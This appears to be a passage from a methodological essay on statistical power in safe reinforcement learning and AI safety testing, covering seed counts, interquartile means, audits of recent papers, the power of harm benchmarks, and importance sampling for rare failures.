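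On the easiest version of Point Goal, a navigation task, five of the safe methods had published average costs between 24.8 and 25.2. Tomilin and colleagues counted the three below the limit of 25 as safe and the two above it as unsafe. These averages differ by at most 0.4, while the half-width on this task was around 5% of the average, or 1.25 if that figure applies to cost. The differences also matter little to someone who will deploy one policy. Many safe methods are designed to use up their cost budget, because doing so usually earns more reward. If a method's average cost is right at the limit and its policies are spread evenly around that average, about half of them exceed the limit.

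Extra seeds also help more with finding unsafe policies than with measuring averages. By the earlier calculation, if five seeds all test as safe, up to 45% of seeds could still be unsafe, and with 20 seeds that limit falls to 14%. Researchers could estimate the unsafe share directly from the 1,280 CRAX runs by counting how many of the 20 policies for each method and task ended up over the budget.

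Fast simulation makes it practical to train with many more seeds. In CRAX, a full training run of the unconstrained method on Reacher Reach takes 13 minutes on one graphics processor. At that speed, the 59 clean seeds needed to show that at most 5% of seeds are unsafe would take about 13 hours, not including testing.

### When the training data varies too

In the experiments above, changing the seed also changes the training data, because the agent collects its own data as it learns. Language models often train on examples collected beforehand. If a team changes the seed but reuses the same examples, its runs leave out the variation that would come from collecting new ones.

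Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, separated the two. They took an AI agent that operates websites from screenshots and trained it to correct specific mistakes. On a copy of the job site Indeed, for example, the agent often failed to click the remote-jobs filter because it wrongly treated the filter as already on. They scored each trained agent by how often it took the right action on screens from new attempts at the task.

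An earlier draft of the paper reported 0 successes out of 14 for the Indeed repair and concluded that training could not fix the mistake. Training the agent with five seeds produced success rates of 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76%. For 14 independent trials, the zero-event formula gives an upper bound of 19% on the success rate, but the average over the five seeds was 53%. A team makes the same error as the draft when it treats a clean safety test of one policy as proof about a method.

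Sahu and Pandey then collected three separate batches of data for each of three tasks and trained on every batch with the same eight seeds, giving 24 runs per task. Testing the same agent again gave the same result, so test noise was negligible. The seed accounted for at most about 10% of the variance on any task. On the Indeed task, the hardest of the three, the choice of batch accounted for 48%, and neither the batch nor the seed explained most of the rest. Sahu and Pandey attribute this unexplained variance to randomness that the seed does not control. With only one run for each combination of batch and seed, it could also include seeds that work well with one batch and badly with another.

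Using the published standard deviations for the Indeed task, we calculate that the 24 runs in this grid estimate the average success rate only about as precisely as five independent runs, each with a new batch and a new seed. More seeds would hardly help, because the grid would still contain only three batches. The design effect applies here because runs are grouped by batch, just as episodes are grouped by seed.

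The choice of data also affected how many runs were disastrous. When each run had its own independent batch, 3 out of 10 ended with a success rate below 10%. When the runs used different samples from a single batch, none of 24 did. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.02). A team with only the 24 runs would calculate that at most 12% of runs are disastrous, far below the 30% in the independent runs. That limit would be correct only for training on that one batch.

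In another check, Sahu and Pandey tested 23 trained agents only on screens where the right action was to click the filter. Seven of the 23 were disastrous, meaning they had failed to learn the correction, so the failures did not come from mixing different kinds of screens in the test. Such a failure is not necessarily dangerous, but a failure to learn a safety rule could look much the same.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, found a similar drop with fewer runs. They fine-tuned a language model to reason in Greek, using supervised training instead of reinforcement learning. Three runs that differed only in seed scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on a set of reasoning questions. The 7.7-point gap between the best and worst runs was larger than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe that they had measured.

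They describe this as roughly one run in three landing about eight points low. Three runs are too few to estimate that frequency well, since one bad run in three is compatible with a true share anywhere from 1% to 91%. The bad run scored 36% on logic questions, compared with more than 54% in the other two runs, and failed to give its answer in the requested format 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3%. Yet all three runs reasoned in Greek essentially all the time. One measure can therefore be stable across runs while another varies, and a method with very consistent rewards could still have inconsistent violation rates.

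### Seed budgets for small differences

The guide to training language models that defended some single-seed measurements is much stricter about comparisons. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, uses a version of the earlier formula for comparing two policies, with seeds in place of episodes:

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2},$$

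where n is the number of seeds for each method, Δ is the difference we want to detect and σ is the standard deviation between runs with different seeds. With σ at five percentage points, a two-sided 5% false-positive rate and 80% power, it takes 16 seeds per method to detect a gain of five points, 44 for three points and 99 for two. Halving the difference quadruples the number of seeds.

Verma warns against using the variation between checkpoints of a single run, or between questions in a test, as σ when calculating how many seeds a study needs. A less variable training setup can also reduce the number of seeds needed. In one of Verma's comparisons, a compressed version of a model had about a third of the full version's standard deviation, so it needed about seven seeds instead of 56.

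For safety, I would be careful with that kind of saving. A low standard deviation could mean that the method is reliable, or that its bad runs have not turned up yet. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that they would need about 11 seeds per version to detect their largest effect, based on a standard deviation of 4.4 points. But they estimated that standard deviation from only three runs, and its 95% interval runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points. Across that interval, their formula gives anywhere from 3 to about 400 seeds.

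The formula also gives discouraging results when two methods differ in how often they produce unsafe policies. Suppose 10% of one method's seeds produce unsafe policies and 5% of the other's do. Even if testing could classify every policy perfectly, detecting this difference with 80% power would take about 430 seeds per method. This number doesn't depend on how often the unsafe policies commit violations, as long as they all have the same violation rate and the other policies have none.

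### Failures that these experiments could miss

Except for the 250 runs in PuddleWorld, most of these experiments are too small to find a failure that affects 1% of runs. The table shows the chance that each experiment would contain no example of a failure that affects 5% or 1% of runs, assuming independent runs.

| Experiment | Runs of one method on one task | Misses a 5% failure | Misses a 1% failure |
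|---|---|---|---|
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | 3 | 86% | 97% |
| Henderson and colleagues | 10 | 60% | 90% |
| Sahu and Pandey, independent batches | 10 | 60% | 90% |
| Tomilin and colleagues | 20 | 36% | 82% |
| Colas and colleagues | 42 | 12% | 66% |
| Patterson and colleagues, PuddleWorld | 250 | under 0.01% | 8% |

These teams mostly found common failures, with bad runs occurring at rates of 5% to 30%. Those rates don't show how often bad runs occur in general, because small experiments can hardly detect rarer failures, and teams are more likely to investigate and publish a method's instability when it is large enough to notice.

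The table applies only if a bad run is easy to recognise, as it is when an agent fails to learn the task. A policy that performs well but very occasionally does something dangerous is harder to spot, because a short test usually misses the dangerous episodes and an average can hide them. Neither the score nor its variation between seeds would then reveal the problem.

I think these experiments are strong evidence against judging a method from three or five runs. But they don't provide a typical rate of unsafe seeds that we could apply to a new method, and we can learn very little from them about violations that are rare within every policy.

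### The interquartile mean

One way to handle erratic runs is to report the interquartile mean, which is the average of the scores after dropping the best and worst quarters. Agarwal and colleagues proposed it for reinforcement learning in 2021, and many researchers now use it to compare algorithms.

One very good or very bad run can change an ordinary average a lot, especially in a small study, but it has much less effect on the interquartile mean. Patterson and colleagues say the interquartile mean is most useful for combining results from many tasks, as its inventors intended. In a collection of Atari games, for example, nearly every algorithm does well at Pong and nearly every algorithm fails at Montezuma's Revenge. Dropping the highest and lowest scores keeps such games from dominating the comparison.

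For safety, the same property is a serious drawback. If four of 20 trained policies violate the safety condition in every episode and the other 16 never do, the average violation rate is 20% but the interquartile mean is zero. It would still be zero with five bad policies. In the network-defence experiment described earlier, the interquartile mean would have been perfect despite the one disastrous run.

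Besides the cliff-jumping agents mentioned earlier, Patterson and colleagues saw DQN agents in Lunar Lander fly off into space and lose points until the episode ended. The interquartile mean could leave these agents out too.

When failures are more common, they affect the interquartile mean, but it can still be hard to interpret. Sahu and Pandey found that their ten runs on the Indeed task seemed to form two groups, about 40% with success rates near 9% and 60% with rates near 80%. The evidence for two groups is suggestive (p = 0.07 on a standard test). They reported an interquartile mean of 56%, with an interval from 19% to 81%. Someone who trained the agent once would probably get a result far from 56%, and would want to know the chance of getting a run in the lower group.

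Combining tasks can hide even more violations. Suppose a team pools the violation rates from eight tasks with the same number of runs on each, and the method is unsafe in every run on two tasks and safe in every run on the other six. The unsafe runs are exactly a quarter of the total, so the interquartile mean excludes all of them and is zero.

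## What published safety experiments had the power to show

Many common practices in safe reinforcement learning come from two collections of benchmark tasks. OpenAI published the first, Safety Gym, in 2019. In *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard approach and tested several algorithms for later researchers to build on. The second collection, *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), summarizes each algorithm's performance on a task by its average reward, as a multiple of the reward earned by PPO, an algorithm that ignores cost, and its average cost, as a multiple of the cost limit. Average costs appear in grey if they exceed the limit and in black otherwise.

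Averages like these show large differences well. On a speed-limit task with the HalfCheetah robot, PPO's average cost was about 37 times the limit, while all but one of the other eight algorithms stayed within it. Averages are less informative about how often a policy exceeds the limit. Because costs are never negative, an average of x times the limit means that at most a fraction x of episodes can exceed it (Markov's inequality). One algorithm counted as compliant averaged 0.04 times the limit on the HalfCheetah task, so at most 4% of its episodes went over. Another, also counted as compliant, averaged 0.94 on a navigation task, so up to 94% of its episodes could have gone over.

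Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, propose also measuring the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each episode, since an average cost doesn't distinguish rare severe events from frequent mild ones. *SB-TRPO* (2025) sets the allowed cost to zero and reports a safety probability as well as averages. But it uses five seeds and averages reward and cost over the last 50 training episodes, while the policy is still changing. Even 50 violation-free episodes from one fixed policy would only give an upper bound of 5.8% on its violation rate.

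Small numbers of seeds are common too. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) first used three seeds, then added three more to check the method's stability. On the BallCircle task, the average cost rose from 0.06 of the limit with three seeds to 0.26 with all six, so the three new seeds must have averaged about 0.46, nearly eight times as much as the first three. The paper concludes that the method is stable, and the averages stayed within the limit. But the first three seeds were a poor guide to the costs of the next three, just as three seeds gave Tomilin and colleagues a misleadingly narrow interval on two tasks.

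### Four designs from 2026

Four recent papers publish enough detail to work out what their designs can support. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) combines a safety proof with a large test. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) aims to reduce the number of times a robot falls while it learns to walk. The other two papers, both by Tetteh and Fleming (2026), test the same idea. *Seeing Before Colliding* reported in June that a vision-language model, which matches images with text, could make driving policies safer by warning of collisions during training. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* withdrew much of that claim in September.

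These papers are not a random sample, so they can't show how common their designs are. The table's last two columns apply the earlier formulas for clean tests to give the lowest 95% upper bounds each design could produce. The bounds on unsafe seeds assume that every test classifies its policy correctly, which is optimistic for short tests.

| Study and task | Seeds × episodes | Violation | Published result | Lowest bound on one policy's violation rate | Lowest bound on share of unsafe seeds |
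|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues, both tasks | 10 × 1,000 | Leaving the safe region | 100% safe, with a proof | 0.3% | 26% |
| Tetteh and Fleming (June), MetaDrive Medium | 5 × 20 | Cost over 100 | Rate falls from 41% to 26% | 14% | 45% |
| Tetteh and Fleming (September), MetaDrive Easy | 3 × 50 | Cost over 100 | Rate rises from 14.0% to 32.7% | 5.8% | 63% |
| The same, MetaDrive Medium | 5 × 50 | Cost over 100 | No detectable change | 5.8% | 45% |
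| The same, MetaDrive Hard | 10 × 50 | Cost over 100 | Rate falls from 31.6% to 19.4% | 5.8% | 26% |
| The same, Bullet | 6 × 200 | Cost over 100 | No detectable change | 1.5% | 39% |
| Daneshmand and colleagues, three tasks | 10, counted during training | A fall | 21 to 255 times fewer falls than PPO | None | None |

Only Yun and colleagues recorded no violations, so only their results reach the bounds in their row. On MetaDrive Hard, for example, several of Tetteh and Fleming's policies had a violation in 10 of 50 episodes, which gives an upper bound of 32% on the violation rate. But Tetteh and Fleming claim that one method is safer than another, not that any policy is safe, and that claim depends on the difference between two rates.

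### A proof and 10,000 clean episodes

Yun and colleagues add a safety layer to an ordinary trained policy. Before each action, the layer simulates a backup policy that tries to steer the robot into a small region where a simple controller is known to keep it safe. It then changes the trained policy's proposed action only as much as needed for the backup policy to still be able to reach that region. They prove that the robot never leaves the safe region, whatever action the trained policy proposes.

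Unlike a test, the proof covers every episode and every version of the trained policy, provided that the equations of motion are known and free of randomness, the layer enforces its constraints exactly, and the backup policy can recover from every starting state. The backup policy is itself trained, so a bad seed for it, but not for the main policy, could break the last condition.

The test shows whether the software provides the safety that was proved. The layer checks its constraints only at a finite number of moments, and a programming error could make it fail entirely. Yun and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes on each of two tasks, steering a simple vehicle within a lane and flying a quadrotor under a ceiling, and saw no violations. If the remaining errors caused violations independently across episodes and at the same rate for every seed, the upper bound on the violation rate for each task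 would be 0.03%. The tasks were also demanding. The quadrotor's target path was a loop that peaked at 3.5 metres, above the 3-metre ceiling, so every episode pushed it towards a violation. The experiments did not test whether a real quadrotor obeys the equations.

The comparison methods show why both proofs and test results matter. A standard algorithm with a large penalty for violations, and no proof, also completed 10,000 lane-keeping episodes without a violation, so the test results alone gave no reason to prefer the proven method on that task. On the quadrotor, the same algorithm was safe in 99.9% of episodes, and its worst violation was 4 millimetres. A method called MPS, which the paper groups with the provably safe ones, violated the lane limits in 2.2% of episodes. Yun and colleagues link this to their test conditions, in which the controller acts only at intervals.

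The paper also usefully reports the share of safe episodes over all seeds, a summary of safety per seed and the size of the worst violation. The per-seed summary shows that unsafe methods can differ greatly in how consistent they are across seeds. MPS was safe in about 98% of episodes on nearly every seed. SAC-Lagrangian, which adjusts its penalty for cost during training, was safe in 30% of lane-keeping episodes overall, but the 95% interval for its per-seed summary ran from 0% to 67%. However, the summary is an interquartile mean, so it can leave out the worst seeds. On the quadrotor, the large-penalty algorithm scored 100% on this summary despite its violations. The result for the worst seed would have been more useful.

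### A safety gain that disappeared

Tetteh and Fleming compared their method with PPO-Lagrangian, a standard algorithm that penalises cost. The June paper's main evidence that the benefit carried over to new environments came from MetaDrive Medium, a driving simulation with moderate traffic. The share of episodes with a cost over 100, four times the budget, fell from 41% to 26%. Tetteh and Fleming gave a 95% interval of −26 to −5 percentage points for the change and marked the result as significant.

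That interval looks too narrow. The usual formula gives −28 to −2 if the 100 episodes per method are independent, but they came from only five policies. Assuming an intraclass correlation of 0.05, in line with the team's later data, the interval widens to roughly −33 to +3, which includes zero.

In September, Tetteh and Fleming no longer found the effect when they tested each policy on 50 episodes, with fixed traffic and a fresh simulator every time. The rates were 26% for the standard algorithm and 28% for theirs. They caution that the trained policies had changed as well as the test, so they can't isolate the cause. They also found that the June paper's test scenarios had already appeared in training. The simulator chooses a scenario by dividing the requested number by the size of the scenario pool and taking the remainder. The June paper had enlarged the pool to 10,000 to avoid an overlap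 with training, but it requested scenarios 10,000 to 10,019, which became scenarios 0 to 19 of the training pool.

To explain its results, the June paper argued that merging traffic on Medium gave the vision-language model time to see a collision coming. It attributed the lack of a clear gain on Hard mainly to how training adjusted the penalty for cost, not to the model's warnings. In the September results, performance improved on Hard but not on Medium. The team also looked for advance warning directly in a racing task and found that none of the model's scores rose before a collision.

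The June paper's main claim was that, on that racing task, only the new method kept a substantial reward while staying within the cost budget on most seeds. Four of five seeds were within the budget, but this is compatible with up to 66% of future seeds going over it. A bigger problem was that the reward included a bonus that the method added for images the model scored highly. In September, Tetteh and Fleming measured the reward without the bonus, and it fell from 31.8 to 0.06. None of the policies they tested completed the first of the track's seven stages, and lower costs were largely the result of driving less far.

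### Working from the results of each seed

The September paper reports the violation rate for every seed, so we can check its claims. On MetaDrive Hard, the rates ranged from 14% to 60% for the standard algorithm and from 6% to 40% for the new one. We calculate intraclass correlations of about 0.06 and 0.04. With 50 episodes per seed, the design effects are 3.8 and 2.8, so 500 episodes from ten policies provide as much information as 130 to 180 independent episodes.

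If we treat all the episodes as independent, the fall from 31.6% to 19.4% has a p-value of about 0.00001, but if we compare the ten rates per method with Welch's t-test, p is 0.03. Tetteh and Fleming avoided treating episodes as independent by resampling whole seeds, which gave an interval of −21.8 to −3.2 percentage points for the change. But they compared the methods in four settings, and multiplying the Welch p-value by four to correct for this raises it to 0.11.

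The Hard experiment is worth repeating, but I wouldn't choose a method based on its result. When the team trained its method again with the same settings, the combined rate for the four seeds used in both sets of runs changed by 11.5 points, almost as much as the improvement itself. Some of the improvement may also come from policies that hardly drive. With the new method, 29% of episodes had no cost and almost no reward, compared with 5% for the standard algorithm.

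The new method did worse on MetaDrive Easy, and the interval from resampling seeds (+5.3 to +35.3 points) excludes zero. This is weak evidence with only three seeds per method, as Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge. Resampling so few seeds usually gives an interval that is too narrow, and Welch's test gives p = 0.17.

Of the two settings with no detectable change, Bullet, a simulated car task, is more informative. Its interval runs from −3.1 to +1.9 points, which rules out a large effect either way. The interval on Medium runs from −8.8 to +14.0, so the method could still be considerably better or worse there. The Bullet policies differed from one another by no more than we would expect by chance, so their 1,200 episodes per method gave nearly as much information as 1,200 independent ones. Researchers can't assume that this will happen, but they can check afterwards if they keep the results of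 each seed.

### Falls during training

Daneshmand and colleagues aim to reduce falls during training, because training can damage a real robot. Their method hands control to a separate recovery policy whenever the robot leaves a safe region. On HalfCheetah, it averaged 15 falls over all of training, compared with 3,899 for PPO. On Ant, a four-legged robot, it averaged 866, compared with 37,600 for PPO.

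Ten seeds are plenty for differences this large. The new method also reached its reward target on Ant with all ten seeds, while PPO reached it with none (p ≈ 0.00001, Fisher's exact test). Smaller differences need more seeds. If three of ten seeds succeeded with one method and five of ten with another, p would be 0.65. CPO, a constrained algorithm, averaged 838 falls on Ant, slightly fewer than the new method's 866, but the runs varied so much that this experiment would usually miss any difference smaller than about 500 falls. Daneshmand and colleagues accordingly claim that the new method earns a higher reward than CPO on Ant, but don't claim that it falls less often.

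The headline ratios depend on whether they include the recovery policy's falls during its own training. Daneshmand and colleagues report that including those falls reduces the advantage over PPO from 255 times to 21 times on HalfCheetah, and from 43 times to 2 times on Ant, if the recovery policy is used for only one training run. More seeds would not settle which falls to count.

The number of training falls also doesn't give the violation rate of the finished policy. On HalfCheetah, 15 falls in 8 million steps come to about one fall in 500 full-length episodes, but that average covers thousands of successive versions of the policy. With the recovery policy switched off, the finished Ant policies still averaged 90 falls in testing, against 939 for PPO. The paper claims only a reduction in training falls.

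One of the paper's smaller comparisons shows how much results can vary between batches of seeds. A version of the method without one component earned an average reward of 3,870 on HalfCheetah with five seeds and 2,608 in a separate batch of ten. Based on the first figure, another component had looked like the largest single improvement on that task. The paper reports both figures and says that the size of the gain depends on the batch.

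### Kaur's audit of language-model tests

Kaur carried out a similar audit of eight collections of prompts that researchers use to test the safety of language models. The calculation uses the number of prompts in each collection and assumes the rest. Suppose one model gives a harmful answer to 1% of prompts and another to 0.5%. The probability of detecting the difference, at a 5% false-positive rate, is:

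| Test | Prompts | Power |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% |

None of the eight experiments reaches 80% power, which would take about 3,700 prompts per model. Half of them would reach it if the harm rate were 8%.

Kaur also calculates the probability that a model would pass a test with no harmful answers, and calls this false certification. If the true harm rate is 0.1%, the probability is 73% on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, and 59% on AdvBench. If the rate is 1%, the probability is 0.5% on AdvBench and below 5% on seven of the eight tests. A test can therefore be too small to show that one model is safer than another but large enough to rule out a harm rate of 1%.

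The harm rates are assumptions, the same for every test. Kaur says that published estimates are sparse and the exact percentages could change, but that the broad conclusion should hold that these tests are adequate at a harm rate of 1% and inadequate at 0.01%. The tests also measure different things, so I would not rank them by power. The lowest and highest power figures belong to XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests, and SafetyBench, which consists of multiple-choice questions, and neither test counts harmful answers.

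The figures also treat prompts as independent, when many are variations on a common template. Using a beta-binomial model, we calculate that if AdvBench's prompts came in families of 25 with an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the chance of falsely certifying a model with a 1% harm rate would rise from 0.5% to about 8%. The prompts may also differ from those that users write. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found the test prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. That comparison covers only ordinary use, and the tests may represent deliberate attacks better.

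### When a clean result is strong evidence

Low power doesn't make a clean result worthless. In Kaur's comparison of a harm rate p with half of p, introduced earlier, a clean result on n prompts multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

$$\left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^n\approx e^{-np/2}.$$

For exactly one harmful answer, the factor is about twice as large as for none, because any given answer is twice as likely to be harmful at the higher rate. The two results are equally strong evidence, in opposite directions, when the number of harmful answers expected at the higher rate, np, is ln 2, or about 0.69. Above that, a clean result is the stronger evidence. With 520 prompts, this happens when the higher rate is above about one in 750.

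At a rate of 1%, we would expect about five harmful answers from the worse model. A clean result, with no harmful answers, therefore cuts the odds of the higher rate by a factor of 14. Even one harmful answer cuts them by a factor of 7, because one is far fewer than five. At a rate of 0.01%, a clean result cuts the odds by less than 3%, while a single harmful answer nearly doubles them.

The evidence needed before deployment depends on how much harm a wrong decision would do. Kaur considers a regulator who starts with even odds that a model is unsafe and regards releasing an unsafe model as 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. The regulator would need to cut those odds by a factor of 100, which takes 915 clean prompts if the higher rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. The largest of the eight tests has 2,100 prompts. If a test is limited to 100,000 prompts, a clean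 result can't halve the odds when the higher rate is below about one in 70,000.

The limit is much less severe for a test that separates safe models from unsafe ones more sharply. In Kaur's illustration, a team of attackers gets a harmful answer from an unsafe model 90% of the time and from an acceptable one 10% of the time. One failed attempt cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of 9, the same reduction as about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. If the team also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, one failure cuts the odds by a factor of only 1.5. The team therefore has to know how often its attack works on models that are safe enough to release, as well as how often it works on unsafe ones.

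## Tests that search for rare failures

The attackers in Kaur's illustration deliberately search for failures, so they learn far more from each attempt than they would from an ordinary prompt. A team can test a robot in the same way by starting more episodes in dangerous situations. The robot will then have more violations than in ordinary use, but the team can correct for this if it knows how much it changed the probability of each starting situation.

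### Importance sampling

Statisticians call this importance sampling. Let g(x) be the probability that an ordinary episode begins in situation x. The team chooses a second distribution, q(x), that favours dangerous starts. This is the proposal distribution. The team draws n starts from it, runs the policy once from each, and records c = 1 for a violation and c = 0 otherwise. Each result gets the weight w = g(x)/q(x), which is small for starts that the proposal picks too often and large for starts that it picks too rarely. The estimated violation rate is

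$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,c_i .$$

This estimate is unbiased, which means that it equals the true rate on average over many repeated tests. To see why, let f(x) be the probability of a violation from start x. The average value of w × c is

$$\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{g(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x)=\sum_x g(x)\,f(x)=p .$$

The proposal cancels out. This only works if the proposal sometimes picks every start from which an ordinary episode could end in a violation.

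Suppose 1% of ordinary episodes start in a narrow gap between obstacles, where the robot touches something 5% of the time. The other 99% start on open floor, where it never touches anything. The true violation rate is therefore 0.05%, or one in 2,000. Under the team's proposal, half of the episodes start in the gap.

| Start | Ordinary share | Share in the proposal | Weight | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
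| Narrow gap | 1% | 50% | 0.02 | 5% |
| Open floor | 99% | 50% | 1.98 | 0% |

In 1,000 episodes, about 500 start in the gap and 25 of those end in a violation. Each violation counts as 0.02, so the total is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.5/1,000, or 0.05%. An ordinary test of 1,000 episodes would most likely produce no violations.

The variance of the estimate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)=\frac{1}{n}\left[\sum_x \frac{g(x)^2 f(x)}{q(x)}-p^2\right].$$

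In the example, the standard error after 1,000 episodes is about 20% of the true rate, compared with 141% for an ordinary test. The ordinary test would need 51 times as many episodes to be as precise.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) splits this variance into two parts, one that shrinks as violations become more common under the proposal and one that grows when some violations have much larger weights than others. All the violations in the example have the same weight, so only the first part matters. Starting every episode in the gap would halve the variance again, but the team would then learn nothing about the open floor. If violations could happen there too, running more episodes from the gap would not correct the estimate.

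### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting copies the episodes that come closest to a violation, without changing the starting situations. The team needs a score that measures how close an episode is to a violation, such as the robot's distance from the nearest obstacle. It sets a series of levels on that score, ending at a violation, then runs a batch of episodes and saves the simulator's state whenever one reaches the first level. It starts the next batch from those saved states, counts how many episodes reach the second level, and repeats the process for each later level. The estimated violation rate is the product of the fractions of each batch that reached the next level.

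If one episode in ten reaches the first level, one in ten of those reaches the second, and so on to the fourth level, which is a violation, the violation rate is one in 10,000. With 1,000 runs per level, the standard error would be about 19% of that rate under ideal conditions. An ordinary test would need about 280,000 episodes to be as precise.

The method depends on a score that rises gradually before a violation. That works for a robot drifting towards a wall, but not for a sensor that fails without warning. The method also needs randomness after the copying point, because otherwise all the copies of an episode would end the same way.

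### A humanoid that fell once in 110,000 episodes

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, applied importance sampling to two kinds of trained policy. One drove a simulated car and failed if the car hit a wall. The other had to keep a simulated humanoid standing and failed if the humanoid fell. The team could choose the shape of the track or the humanoid's initial pose, but could not control the randomness during an episode.

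Uesato and colleagues needed to predict failures to choose dangerous starts, but the finished humanoid policy failed too rarely to learn from. After fewer than 300,000 episodes of training, it fell only about once in 110,000 episodes. They therefore used the training records. Policies from earlier in training fall more often, and if they fall from the same kinds of pose, their falls show which poses are dangerous for the finished policy. The team trained a neural network on these records to predict the chance of failure from the starting situation, the stage of training and the amount of random exploration. The predicted chances can be inaccurate as long as they rank the starts by danger in roughly the right order.

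The simplest use of the predictor is to find a single failure. For each humanoid test episode, the team drew 10,000 ordinary poses and ran the policy from the one with the highest predicted risk. The table gives the lowest, median and highest average number of episodes needed to find a failure across five policies.

| Task | Ordinary testing | With the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 200 / 1,000 / 2,700 | 3 / 5 / 11 |
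| Humanoid | 60,000 / 110,000 / 180,000 | 19 / 33 / 56 |

For the median humanoid policy, this cut the search from 77 hours to six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. A simpler search, which reran the poses that had caused falls in training, took a median of 10,000 episodes. It found no failures in one policy because that policy had learned to handle all of those poses.

Finding a fall doesn't show how often falls happen, so Uesato and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate the rate. They show that the best proposal distribution picks each start x in proportion to g(x) times the square root of f(x), where g(x) is the start's ordinary probability and f(x) is its probability of failure. The square root appears because even a dangerous start leads to failure only some of the time. In practice, they drew a start from the ordinary distribution, kept it with a probability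 equal to the square root of its predicted risk, and otherwise drew again.

They counted an estimate as good if it was within a factor of three of the true failure rate, which they had measured with 5 million ordinary episodes for driving and 20 million for the humanoid. To get a good estimate 95% of the time, importance sampling needed 750 episodes for driving and 15,000 for the humanoid, compared with 11,000 and 510,000 for ordinary testing. This reduction in episodes is much smaller than in the search for a single failure, because an estimate has to cover every way of failing, while a search can stop at the easiest one.

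The method also helped the team choose a checkpoint. They compared 50 versions of the humanoid policy from different stages of one training run. After 500,000 ordinary test episodes in total, 36 of the 50 had not failed, so ordinary testing gave no way to choose between them. With importance sampling, the team picked a version that was more than three times as reliable as the average pick from ordinary testing. The last version was not the safest, since reliability went up and down during training.

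The five policies for each task also differed from one another. The worst driving policy crashed about 13 times as often as the best, and the worst humanoid policy fell three times as often as the best. These differences are not test noise, since each policy ran for 5 million ordinary episodes, which would give about 83 falls for the worst humanoid policy and 28 for the best. But the seed may not be the only cause. The driving policies came from a procedure that trains five learners together and adjusts their settings during training, and each humanoid policy was the best checkpoint of its run. Without that selection, the humanoid policies might have differed more.

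### When the proposal misses a failure

The predictor works only if the finished policy fails in the same situations as earlier policies. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that if it underestimates the risk of some starting conditions, a small test will often report a failure rate that is too low.

The two-region example shows how this happens. Suppose the robot also touches an obstacle in one of every 1,000 episodes that start on open floor. The true violation rate is then 0.149%, three times the original rate. If the team uses the same proposal for 1,000 episodes, it has a 61% chance of seeing no violation on open floor. In that case, the estimate will be around 0.05%, with an apparent standard error of 0.01 percentage points, just as if the open floor were perfectly safe. The real standard error is 14 times larger than the apparent one.

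In the other 39% of tests, at least one open-floor violation occurs, and each adds about 0.2 percentage points to the estimate. These high estimates balance the low ones across many tests, so the method is still unbiased, but a team that runs the test only once doesn't benefit from that averaging.

In this case, importance sampling is also less precise than ordinary testing, because its variance is 32% higher. Even the best proposal, which would start only 7% of episodes in the gap, would reduce the variance by just a quarter. Searching helps a lot only when most failures happen in situations the team can identify in advance.

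The usual warning signs don't help much. Many researchers check the effective sample size, which falls when a few observed weights are much larger than the rest. Yang and colleagues simulated a proposal that covered one side of a failure region and neglected the other. Most batches contained nothing from the neglected side, so the weights looked far more even than they were. *Geometry-informed importance sampling for rare events* (2026) adds that even a well-chosen proposal can produce extreme weights. Its error bound holds only if every sample falls in a region where the weights are moderate, and that region has to grow with the number of samples.

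Uesato and colleagues suggest running an ordinary test alongside the guided one, and using the ordinary result if it finds several failures. This at most doubles the number of episodes and guards against common failures that the predictor missed, but not rare ones. They also argue that their estimates must have covered the important failures, because otherwise the results would have varied much more. They were able to check this against millions of ordinary episodes, but a team that needs the method usually can't run that many.

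### Upper bounds from weighted episodes

A safety claim needs an upper confidence bound as well as an estimate. The Clopper–Pearson bound no longer applies, because each violation is now counted by its weight instead of as one. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* points out that rare-event methods usually give a point estimate or an interval valid only for large samples, and that neither is enough for a certificate.

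*PACK\** (2026), a paper on protein design, explains that the test can miss a rare event with a huge weight, so any finite upper bound needs an assumption about the weights or a separate limit on what the sample missed. CVaR has the same problem when costs have no ceiling. In its experiments, *PACK\** cuts off large weights and sets a limit in advance on their average excess above the cutoff.

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, limit the weights by design. They draw a share α of the starts from a set that they expect to be dangerous and the rest from the ordinary distribution. No weight can then exceed W = 1/(1 − α). With confidence 1 − β, the true violation rate is at most

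$$\hat p+\sqrt{\frac{2\hat V\ln(2/\beta)}{n}}+\frac{7\,W\ln(2/\beta)}{3(n-1)},$$

where V̂ is the observed variance of the weighted results. The bound assumes that the episodes are independent and that the team can calculate both distributions exactly. It does not assume that the dangerous set contains every failure.

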